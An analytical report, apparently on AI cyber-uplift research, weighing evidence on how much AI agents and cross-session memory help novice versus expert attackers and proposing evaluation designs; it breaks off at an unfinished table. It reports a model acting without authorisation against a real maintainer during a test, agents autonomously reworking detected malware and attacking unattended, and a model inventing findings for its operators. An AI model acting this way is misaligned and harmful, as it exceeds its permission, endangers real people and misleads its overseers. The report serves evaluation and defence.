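In the UK institute's incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation against a real software project and its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. It later replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. AISI reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that this did not make the model less likely to attack.

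AISI's staff are among the most experienced at running such tests, and they still did not foresee what the agent would do. An operator's skill evidently does not guarantee control over a capable agent, and a novice would probably have less control. An agent that picks its own targets may alert defenders or expose the attacker. As models take over the technical work of an attack, an expert's remaining advantage may be noticing when the agent has gone wrong and stopping it in time.

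## Studies of whether results depend on the operator's skill

Capability tests leave the operator out, so they cannot show whether an expert gets more from an agent than a novice does. That evidence has to come from records of criminals using AI or from experiments with volunteers. Two mid-2026 studies of criminals seem to disagree. Cisco Talos concluded that an operator's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI, while Guru and colleagues at Anthropic found that skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk measure.

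### How the two studies judged skill and results

Talos worked from files that malicious users had left behind by mistake. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Talos collected many of these logs, along with instruction files and programs the operators had built. It described about ten operations, which it picked to show their range.

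Guru and colleagues started from accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They kept the 832 for which they had enough detail to classify the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

| | Talos | Guru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About ten operations, picked for variety | 832 banned accounts |
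| Basis for judging skill | Analysts' reading of each case | A grade from Claude, based on prompts and tool use |
| Outcome | Quality of what the operator built | Risk score |
| Probably missing | Operators who left no files | Undetected accounts and users of other companies' models |

Talos often rated an operator's skill at running an operation separately from their programming skill. In the three cases where it gave both ratings in full, the operator was a novice-to-intermediate programmer but better at the rest of the work. The bulk-mail operator, for instance, knew enough about email to notice when the delivery figures made no sense, and told the model to find the fault. AI had written most of the software in two of the three cases. These cases suggest a narrower conclusion than Talos drew, which is that AI made up for much of the missing programming skill but the operators still needed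 to know their own field.

Talos sometimes judged skill and results from the same evidence, which weakens its ratings. It recovered no conversations from the credential-theft operation, so it inferred the operator's skill partly from the quality of the tools. If an agent writes clumsy code for a skilled person, Talos would tend to underrate both the person and the result. Operators also differed in ways other than skill. One apparent novice kept telling the model to use as few tokens as possible, and a small budget may explain some of the poor results.

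Guru and colleagues built their score from three parts. "Threat", worth up to 35 points, covers the operator's intent, technical sophistication, efforts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about the operator. "Vulnerability", also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the product in use could automate it. "Impact", worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences.

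Security risk formulas usually multiply such parts, so a zero in any part makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, because they wanted an account with working malicious software but no known victim to stand out. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

### What the weak correlation means

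Technical sophistication is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before measuring its correlation with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in sophistication therefore accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the remaining score. With 832 accounts, the margin of error on the correlation is about 0.06 either way, so the relationship is weak but not zero.

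The true correlation is probably stronger than the measured 0.28, because Claude can only roughly grade skill from prompts. An expert who types "fix it" looks much like a novice who types the same thing, and random errors of this kind pull a correlation towards zero. If 60% of the variation in each measure were real and the rest noise, the underlying correlation would be 0.28 / √(0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.47.

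The choice of accounts may further weaken the measured link between skill and harm. If Anthropic tends to notice an account because either the operator is plainly skilled or the activity is plainly harmful, unskilled people doing little harm would rarely enter the data. Skill and harm would then look less related in the data than they are among all accounts. The scoring could instead make the link look too strong, because automated systems use the same activity to grade sophistication and to help score impact, so one error could raise or lower both.

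Guru and colleagues also report that removing sophistication from the score barely changed the ranking of accounts, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two versions. This is weak evidence about skill. If the rank correlation is close to the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the two published correlations imply that sophistication varied only about a third as much between accounts as the rest of the score. The correlation between the two versions would then be about 0.95 even if sophistication were unrelated to the rest of the score.

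The tasks operators gave the model predicted risk better. The 54 accounts that used it to move between machines inside a network had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. But an operator has to be inside a network before asking for help moving through it, so these requests may reflect skill that Claude's grade missed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the halves contained similar numbers of accounts, chance could explain a rise of about 7 points, but the actual rise was 22.6. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They believe that operators also moved towards riskier work without becoming more skilled, and report seeing more low- and mid-skill people in live operations, though they give no figure. Models also improved that year, which alone could have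 produced such a change.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two conclusions concern different quantities. Suppose a novice scores 5 out of 100 on some measure of success without AI and 35 with it, while an expert scores 60 without it and 75 with it. With AI, the expert does more than twice as well as the novice, so anyone reading their logs would conclude that skill matters greatly. But AI raised the novice's score by 30 points and the expert's by 15.

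Talos could observe only the equivalent of the 35 and the 75, because everyone it studied used AI. Guru and colleagues had the same limitation. Their score is somewhat closer to uplift because it includes the model's contribution, but it also counts harm that never happened and doesn't establish what the operator could have done alone. An operator's skill could therefore strongly affect the quality of their results and still be a poor guide to how worrying their account looks.

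In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who were already skilled, usually with ordinary programming. Low-skill users got little from them compared with ready-made scripts. Novices can already buy underground tools and services that need little expertise, so AI gives them less uplift than a comparison with unaided work would suggest.

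This independent evidence supports Talos on who benefits. But the posts run only to the end of 2025, before the models that made the largest gains on attack tests. The study also covers only people who post about their work, and it leaves out state groups and organised crime.

### Whether building a scaffold is a skill

Researchers still disagree about what produces the best results. Talos credits expertise, whereas Guru and colleagues expect the scaffold to become the main difference between operators. Their leading example is a 2025 espionage campaign that received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, but its scaffold let the model carry out most stages of an attack by itself.

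If building such a scaffold takes expertise, the two positions are nearly the same. The Anthropic study cannot cleanly separate them because its sophistication grade depends partly on whether an operator uses custom or standard tools, so someone who builds an unusual scaffold is likely to get a higher grade for skill.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It describes individuals and small groups attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

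The cases are better evidence that a few people can now do the work of many than that unskilled people can do the work of experts. One of Anthropic's main examples is a state espionage operator. A member of another group had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical, so they cannot be used to estimate how often unskilled attackers succeed. People still picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious intrusions a person directed every step.

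Anthropic argues more persuasively that operators no longer have to build a scaffold. Public frameworks reproduce much of what earlier groups developed for themselves, and some of the operators used them. An experiment at a university security contest also suggests that expert-built scaffolds may have little advantage. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran four agents, each with three models, on the contest's 17 new CTF challenges.

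The best agent, a company's private security assistant, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points and would have come second among the human teams. Claude Code, a general coding agent that anyone can install, scored 4,600. Two scaffolds designed for CTF tasks did much worse, apparently because they restricted the model to a fixed or unfamiliar set of tools. The choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. The best agent scored only 1,100 points with the weakest of the three models.

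Peng and colleagues likewise found that general coding agents beat most specialised ones. A novice who installs a popular coding agent may therefore start with a better scaffold than many specialists would build. Building a good scaffold still takes skill. Maintaining one may too, since the espionage operator in Anthropic's report stepped in mainly to revise the agents' stored instructions. But a novice can obtain a scaffold without that skill, and can't obtain an expert's judgement in the same way.

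### Whether directing an agent is a skill

In the same contest, 41 of the human contestants had access to an AI assistant that recorded conversations, and 38 of them left records of using it. Tang and colleagues report that 64% of those with little security knowledge but much experience with AI reached intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with neither solved one challenge or none. This suggests that knowing how to use AI can partly replace knowing about security.

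Two problems weaken these numbers. Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by how many security challenges a person had already solved with it, so people with "AI expertise" had also practised security tasks. The percentages are also inconsistent with the paper's participant counts, which allow for at most three people with little security knowledge and much AI experience.

In the conversations, experts told the assistant what they suspected and gave it relevant results from their own work. Novices more often gave it the whole challenge and, when that failed, asked again hoping for a better answer. Users with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. Hardly anyone checked the assistant's work closely. Participants typically reported the result of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands.

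The autonomous agents did better than most of the human teams, which used the same family of models. Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the bottleneck because of poor instructions and missing context. A novice who cannot direct an assistant well might therefore do better with an autonomous agent. However, the study had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure uplift.

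### Trials with novices and experts

At least one randomised trial has directly measured how much AI models help people carry out attack tasks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results of the trial, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three multi-stage attacks on practice systems. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not.

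Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with a technical background. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started.

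The trial was too small to settle whether novices gain more from AI. If novices made up half the participants, about 39 had AI and 39 did not. With completion rates near one half, the margin of error on their uplift would be about 22 percentage points, so a real effect of 18 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. RAND would have needed roughly 1,900 participants to reliably detect a 13-point gap between the uplift for novices and for the other participants. Comparing speeds only among people who finished is also a problem, because AI may have enabled slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up.

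Refusals also reduced the benefit of AI. Among participants with AI, half had at least one request refused, and about a fifth needed three or more follow-ups. Almost nobody succeeded at the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so neither skill nor AI could make a visible difference there.

A few months later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to Claude Code running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, two publicly available models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had worked for up to eight hours with chatbots. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

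No novices took part in the retest, so it does not show how well they would install the agent or choose a target. But it is strong evidence against the ceiling claim on practice systems without defenders. It also shows that a human trial can quickly become outdated, because operators' skill can affect the results only while some operators fail the tasks and others succeed, and for these tasks that period was short.

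The clearest evidence that AI helps novices more than experts comes from reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a program does without its source code. In EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), 24 experts and 24 novices each analysed one program with AI and another without it, so the researchers could compare each person's two results. They measured how much a participant understood, divided by the time taken.

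AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, to the level of the experts, but experts did not improve significantly. They identified standard algorithms two to three times as fast with AI, but often spent the saved time on unfamiliar parts of the program. In about a fifth of sessions, participants, including experts, pursued nonexistent flaws that the model had suggested, which sometimes doubled the time they spent.

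The experiment used models of the GPT-4o generation, which mainly answered questions. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone, five times each. On both programs, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood nearly as much as the best group of humans, or more. A statistical test ruled out a shortfall of more than one point on a seven-point scale. The prompt described the task but suggested no strategy, so the models had no help from an expert operator. Kimi K3's weights are public, so its developer cannot withdraw it from an attacker who already has a copy.

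Both programs were small, and the models succeeded by reading large amounts of code into their context windows. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group, would not fit in a million-token window even in compact form. They argue that agents will need a lasting record of their analysis for larger programs. That record would count as cross-session memory if the work took several sessions.

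Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a larger contest, held in November 2025, in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. The teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was 1.69.

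The advantage of teams using AI shrank among the best teams, as would be expected if AI helped weaker people more. It may also have shrunk because the top teams had fewer unsolved challenges left to gain from. The top 5% of the AI group was only six teams, and teams chose for themselves whether to enter with AI. Despite this pattern, Hack The Box, the security training company that ran the contest, argues that entry-level users lack the skill to check and direct AI.

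Other studies are too small or too old to change the overall conclusion. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent on CTF tasks. *Hacking with AI* (DFRLab, 2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with differing experience used either ChatGPT or search engines.

### Why none of this isolates memory

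The hypothesis that memory helps novices more than experts requires four results, all with the same model: novices with and without cross-session memory, and experts with and without it. If N and E stand for the average success of novices and experts, and the subscripts 1 and 0 for having and lacking memory, the relevant quantity is

(N₁ − N₀) − (E₁ − E₀).

A positive value would mean that memory narrows the gap. Neither Talos nor Guru and colleagues measured any of the four under comparable conditions.

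Talos found some operators who had given their agents persistent memories or instruction files, and others who apparently had not. But the two groups also differed in skill, goals, budget and choice of model. When rating one operator's skill, Talos counted the contents of the agent's memory as evidence that the operator understood AI tools. Comparing the operators therefore cannot separate the effect of memory from the effect of skill.

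The risk score used by Guru and colleagues has no component for memory. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, which can load stored instructions at the start of each session, but the study does not compare operators who used this feature with those who did not. The rise in risk over the year cannot be attributed to memory either, because models, scaffolds and detection all changed at once. In Anthropic's later cases, the effect of memory is hard to separate from that of skill, because the only group it describes as keeping campaign records between sessions was also the one with a member who had worked at a security company.

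The human trials provide only indirect evidence about memory. In the reverse-engineering experiment, each participant completed just one task with AI, so the assistant could not have used lessons from an earlier task, yet novices still caught up with experts. At least for that kind of work, AI can narrow the skill gap without cross-session memory, which weakens the argument that memory is what lets novices catch up.

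In the RAND retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. The later model had no memory of the earlier session, but the earlier model had left the target in a changed state. This problem would affect even a well-designed comparison, because clearing an agent's memory does not make it start afresh unless somebody also resets the target.

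## Reported operations in which agents kept and updated their tools

Since late 2025, security companies have described several operations in which attackers let their agents keep material between sessions. These case reports show what the attackers store, who updates it, and whether the agents seem to improve as a result, but they can't provide the missing comparison between novices and experts.

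Updating a tool may only restore what it could do before, because once defenders recognise an attacker's program they can block it until the attacker reworks it. Suppose a program works for ten days before defenders block it, and a programmer needs another ten days to rework it. The attacker can then use it half of the time (10/20). If an agent does the same work in half a day, the share rises to about 95% (10/10.5). The attacker gets nearly twice as much use out of the program, although it does nothing new. Even instant repairs would add no more than another five percentage points.

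Growth would mean that the agent later succeeds against targets that would have defeated it at first, or needs less help with similar ones.

Six operations are the most informative about this difference. Three have GTG numbers, Anthropic's labels for groups that misused its models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, and Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-10007 and GTG-20006. Cisco Talos described Hephaestus and an agent that its operator had named Alex. Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed the sixth, exploit_agent, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

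| Operation | Disclosed | Reported targets | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | November 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful of successful intrusions |
| Hephaestus | August 2026 | Mainly in Southeast Asia | A series of successful intrusions |
| Alex | August 2026 | Apps inside the messaging service Telegram | At least one stolen database, with over 1,300 users |
| GTG-10007 | September 2026 | About 50 organisations | Stolen student and citizen records, access to a retailer's live systems |
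| GTG-20006 | September 2026 | More than 20 organisations | Email records from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records |
| exploit_agent | November 2026 | French media, entertainment and education websites | Stolen data on the server, number of victims unknown |

### Records that let an operation resume

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group ran Claude in its own scaffold, which tracked the progress of each attack and combined results from many sessions. Claude also wrote up what it had found and done. These records let a multi-day attack resume after an interruption without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened, and let one operator take over from another.

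This is cross-session memory, but Anthropic says the model kept a separate record for each target it worked on in parallel. The company does not describe the model applying lessons from one target to another, or any improvement in the scaffold during the campaign. GTG-1002 used memory to continue its attacks, and there is no evidence that its agents repaired their tools or became more capable.

People chose the targets and decided when the agents could move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether the agents could use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

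The operators also had to catch the model's mistakes. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Stored records can make such mistakes more serious, because later sessions build on them. Anyone can discover that a password is false by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is public takes some knowledge of the subject. A novice with the same scaffold and records would probably have missed more of these errors.

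Outside researchers soon questioned Anthropic's account. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, independent researchers had found that agents still needed human input to complete multi-step tasks and automated attacks little better than decades-old tools. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that experts thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and that some suspected the claims were marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) describe similar doubts.

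In 2026, publicly available models completed RAND's multi-stage practice attacks without expert help, so the general doubt about agents' abilities is out of date. It may have been right about the models of September 2025.

The doubt about the percentage is harder to answer. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. Those requests would not include work that people did elsewhere, such as building the scaffold or checking stolen data by hand, so the human share was probably higher than the 10 to 20% that Anthropic reported. That share is also a poor measure of how much the human work mattered, because a decision made in ten minutes can affect an operation more than hours of surveying.

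Anthropic does not seem to have replied to these doubts directly. Its September 2026 report says that attackers of every kind have since adopted the same way of working, but gives no new evidence for the percentage.

### Reworking tools that defenders had detected

GTG-20006 is the clearest case of agents changing an attacker's tools. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state espionage group. The group kept custom programs and stored instructions, called skills, that its agents followed to run each part of the operation. When security products began to detect one of the programs, agents reworked it without waiting for a person. People still chose each target, and otherwise stepped in mainly to revise the skills.

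This is only part of toolkit revision, since the agents changed the group's programs while people changed the agents' instructions. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that agents can improve their work wherever they get a dependable signal of success. An agent can tell when its changes to a program have worked, because a security product either detects the program or doesn't. The group left people to decide whether a written procedure could be better, which is a matter of judgement.

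The agents kept the group's tools working. Anthropic does not report that the reworked programs could do more than the old ones, or that the agents became better at reworking them. It also gives no figures for how long the repairs took or how often they succeeded. It qualifies its claim that attackers can now outpace defenders with "at least in theory".

Some secondary coverage reports that the operation lasted 130 days. Anthropic's report does not give that figure and only dates all its cases to between December 2025 and August 2026. A long operation would show that the group had kept its tools working, which it could do without the agents becoming more capable.

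Automated repair could still matter a great deal to novices. Talos found that unskilled operators could do little to improve the malicious programs AI wrote for them, so they might lose a program for good the first time defenders blocked it. An expert could rework the program by hand, so an agent that makes repairs would give novices an ability experts already have, which is the pattern the hypothesis predicts. The GTG-20006 case can't confirm this, because the group is a state-linked espionage operation and not a novice.

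Upkeep also takes much of an attacker's time when no agent does it. Talos describes a Turkish-speaking operator who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with as many as 582 connected at once. The operator later worked mostly on recovering machines that had dropped out, and little on better ways of reaching new ones. The operator also asked an AI model about running several AI workers continuously and letting them divide the work among themselves, but Talos found no evidence that such a system ever ran.

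### A knowledge base that grew

The best candidate for an operation whose memory grew over time is GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates. It saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each operation and standing instructions, so its agents could resume a campaign midway. Unlike the records that GTG-1002 kept, some of this material was useful for more than one target. Anthropic describes agents that searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment using a knowledge base they added to over time. Other agents surveyed possible targets, and each round's findings widened the next search.

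One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month, though some may not have been real. The monthly total doesn't show whether the workflow improved, because a system that finds three flaws every week reaches a dozen in a month without learning anything. Improvement would mean that later weeks produced more flaws than the first for the same amount of computing, and Anthropic gives no weekly figures.

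Growth is at least plausible here, because the agents tested their ideas on laboratory copies of the products, where a failed attempt had no consequences. He and colleagues found that agents kept improving under similar conditions. But the group's members also kept developing the system, so even a rising rate might have come from their work. They read the results and took part in the intrusions, and they directed their own hands-on efforts only at victims in China.

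The same report describes a second group, GTG-50020, made up of Russian-speaking criminals. It reused a method that had worked, with slight changes, against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The targets were alike, so this fits the experiments in which stored attack programs helped most when the new target closely resembled an old one.

This is weak evidence of growth, though, because Anthropic does not say whether the agents or the group's members adapted the method, how many of the thirty attacks succeeded, or whether the last was more advanced than the first. The group mainly wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed.

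### Systems that ran unattended

An agent can run for months without supervision and learn nothing. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first intrusion with no human involvement at any stage. The system follows security updates to popular web software and attacks sites that have not yet installed them. Two months earlier, Google had not seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

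Neither Otto nor Riley mentions any memory that carries over from one attack to the next, and the system may not need it. Each update gives it new outside information, so it can attempt more and more attacks even if its skill doesn't improve. If it turned one update in ten into a working attack, it would have two attacks after twenty updates and twenty after two hundred.

Google's claim that no person took part applies only to the intrusion. Somebody had to build the system, connect it to several language models and start it. Riley quotes a comment in Russian from the system's configuration file instructing the user to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That wording would make sense if an AI assistant had written the file for its user, and an operator who needed such help may not have been a skilled programmer. But a single comment is weak evidence.

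It is also unclear how well the system worked. The server held data from victims, but Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The number of attempts would be a poor measure of its success, because attack programs written by AI often fail. On 21 October 2026, updates fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, and hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

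According to Riley, unsupervised systems also leave obvious traces for now, which makes them easier to detect. An agent with memory could learn to leave fewer traces, but only if it could tell when defenders had noticed it.

Memory across sessions could hardly have mattered in another operation, which Google described in September 2026, because it was short enough to fit in a single session. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a group of agents, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents dealt with problems without an operator and followed playbooks prepared in advance, which are a fixed skill library.

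Hephaestus suggests that fixed instructions can also support much longer operations. It ran several campaigns over several months, using more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 numbered playbooks. People had designed the system, but it could go from first surveying a target to gaining lasting access without human action.

Talos adds that AI agents could keep improving such packages by analysing their logs, but does not report that this happened with Hephaestus. If agents did this, the growth claim would be true of real attacks. Authorised security testers use similar packages, and Talos found it hard to tell whether operators of this type were working for a client.

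The case of the agent called Alex comes closer to showing that something learned in one session helped in later ones. Alex's operator, a Spanish speaker, stored the agent's identity, memory, working method and standing instructions in files. The operator first guided Alex through tests of a few apps. Once they had settled on a method, Alex worked through a list of targets by itself and reported what it found.

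The operator and agent together were probably more capable after the guided stage, and the gain carried over to new targets. However, that gain came from sessions that a person had directed. Talos describes the same method in each later campaign, so there is no sign that the agent improved further by itself. The agent also kept a diary of its operations, but Talos does not report whether the agent used it later.

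Many operators may use memory just to avoid repeating themselves. In influence operations, which spread propaganda rather than break into computers, Anthropic found stored instructions that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. This can save a lot of work even if the instructions never improve.

Sometimes the agent got stuck and a person took over. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who ran an open-source agent on a DeepSeek model. The agent surveyed targets and tried to break into them by itself. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that the agent's attempts stalled when the targets required a login, and that the attacker then used the agent's findings to break in manually and steal data.

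Here the attacker's own skill decided the outcome, as the ceiling claim predicts. A novice with the same agent would have had the same findings but might not have known how to use them. It is unknown whether a record of earlier attempts would have got the agent past the obstacle, and a stronger model might have managed without one.

### What case reports leave out

Anthropic can observe what attackers do with Claude, but not what they do with other models or by hand. It has a reason to report dramatic cases, which show that its model is powerful and that it catches attackers, but a long list of victims could damage its reputation, so it is hard to tell which way a report might be biased. Microsoft separately reported some of GTG-20006's methods in July 2026, which supports part of Anthropic's account. However, Anthropic is the only source for which work the agents did and which work people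 did.

Investigators also learn only about the operations they detect, and many of these cases involved carelessness. Talos worked from files that operators left behind, and exploit_agent was on an exposed server. The agent that Unit 42 studied exposed its operator's files by mistake. Hunt.io and Diachenko's *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) likewise relies on directories that an attacker left open, which showed an agent surveying the ministry's network in July 2026. An operator who can manage a store of lessons for a year may also be better at hiding it.

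Anthropic bans accounts when it identifies an attack, so it would rarely see an agent improve over a long series of jobs. The group behind the attack can move its stored skills and notes to another account or to a model with public weights, where Anthropic can't track them. The lack of improvement in these reports is therefore only weak evidence that agents don't improve.

Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec, a security company, captured the agent's instructions with a decoy system in the summer of 2026. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the instructions are evidence of what its operators intended, not of how well it would have worked. Poireault does not mention any memory between sessions.

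No report compares an operation with a similar one whose agents forgot everything, and this is the most important gap. The operators of GTG-1002 might have done almost as well by keeping their own notes, and GTG-20006 could have paid programmers to rework its tools, as espionage groups did before. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to each attacker's speed, scale and depth, but does not separate the effect of memory from that of the model. The reports also give few dates for individual successes, so outsiders can't check whether any group broke into its tenth target faster, or with less human help, than its first.

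## How evaluators can measure the effect of memory

An evaluator can give the same agent the same targets with and without its earlier notes, whereas investigators of real attacks have to work with the cases they find. Published advice covers part of what such a test needs. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to increase the number of attempts at each task, and the number of rounds in each attempt, until results level off, and to show that they have. They also ask evaluators to assess resettable and stateful targets separately, because on a small budget most of the gains come from methods that need repeated attempts.

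It is hard to say when results have levelled off. Wei and colleagues cite a curve that often describes R, the average share of tasks an agent solves within k attempts:

R(k) ≈ exp(a·k⁻ᵇ)

Here a is negative and b is positive. (The paper gives b as negative, but success would then fall as attempts increased.) If an agent solves half the tasks in one attempt and b is 0.5, it solves 71% within four attempts, 84% within 16 and 92% within 64. On this curve, an evaluator who stops once doubling the attempts adds less than one percentage point would need about a thousand attempts per task. Evaluators should state their stopping rule, because "until results level off" could mean very different amounts of testing.

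Longer attempts can also stop helping because of problems that memory might reduce. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, agents sometimes kept repeating one command, and the context window became a limit when the scaffold couldn't shorten the record. An agent with better notes might have continued to improve, so a plateau without memory doesn't show where an agent with memory would stop improving.

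Wei and colleagues' most successful method let the agent revise its instructions after each failure, so their results include the effect of learning within a task. But the revisions applied only to that task, so the results cannot show whether the agent uses anything it learned in later tasks.

Wei and colleagues also give a legal reason for testing modified agents: American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable changes to their models. Memory is a foreseeable change because popular coding agents already include it. However, Wei and colleagues exclude outside help from their tests so that any improvement comes from the model and its attempts alone. This makes the model's contribution clearer but leaves out the operator's skill, which is also part of the hypothesis.

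### What the companies' thresholds leave out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous cyber capability. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The upper level, "Critical", requires a model to attack hardened systems without human intervention. Neither definition mentions memory, learning between tasks or the operator's skill.

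The same framework's levels for biological and chemical weapons do depend on the user's skill. A model reaches the High level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model can reach the Critical level by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A similar definition for cyberattacks would require evaluators to measure what novices can do with an agent, which the current definition does not require.

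OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to align with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, comes closer. The cyber risks it covers include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". To test whether a model does that, an evaluator would need operators with different levels of skill, or at least a good substitute for them.

The *Preparedness Framework* covers memory only indirectly, through its rules for testing. OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model, and should use the best scaffolds available. If the best scaffold for a long operation keeps notes between sessions, a test that clears them falls short of that standard. OpenAI also treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, because scaffolds keep improving.

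The framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as "significant new features", makes the old assessment inapplicable. Cross-session memory could reasonably count as such a feature. The framework also lists possible safeguards against a model that acts harmfully by itself, including system designs that deny it "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". "Persist" might mean keep running rather than remember, but either way OpenAI accepts that limits on continuity could reduce risk. Comparing a model's results with memory kept and with memory cleared would show how much protection such a limit provides.

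### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Evaluators can compare novices and experts using an agent that either keeps its memory between tasks or has it cleared before each one. All four groups need the same model, scaffold, tasks and computing budget. The budget has to include the tokens the agent uses to write and read its notes. Otherwise the agent with memory also gets more computing, and evaluators cannot tell whether the memory or the extra computing helped.

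As the RAND retest showed, the evaluator also has to restore each target before the next run.

An operator's learning is harder to reset than an agent's memory. A novice who directs an agent through 20 tasks will learn something even if the agent remembers nothing and the evaluator bans written notes. One way to separate the two effects is to give the agent's accumulated memory to new novices who have not seen the earlier tasks. If they do as well on the next tasks as the original operators, the improvement came from the memory. If they do no better than novices who start with an empty memory, the improvement probably came from what the original operators learned.

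The evaluator should also record every hint an operator gives, because a few unrecorded suggestions from an expert could easily distort the comparison. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a benchmark on which an agent succeeded at 21% of tasks alone and 64% with human assistance. Newer models would need less help, but that 43-point difference is larger than the effect of memory in most of the ablations.

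These four groups would not test the ceiling claim, which requires two more: novices and experts who work without AI.

### A worked example

The success rates in this table are invented.

| Operator | Memory cleared | Memory kept | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
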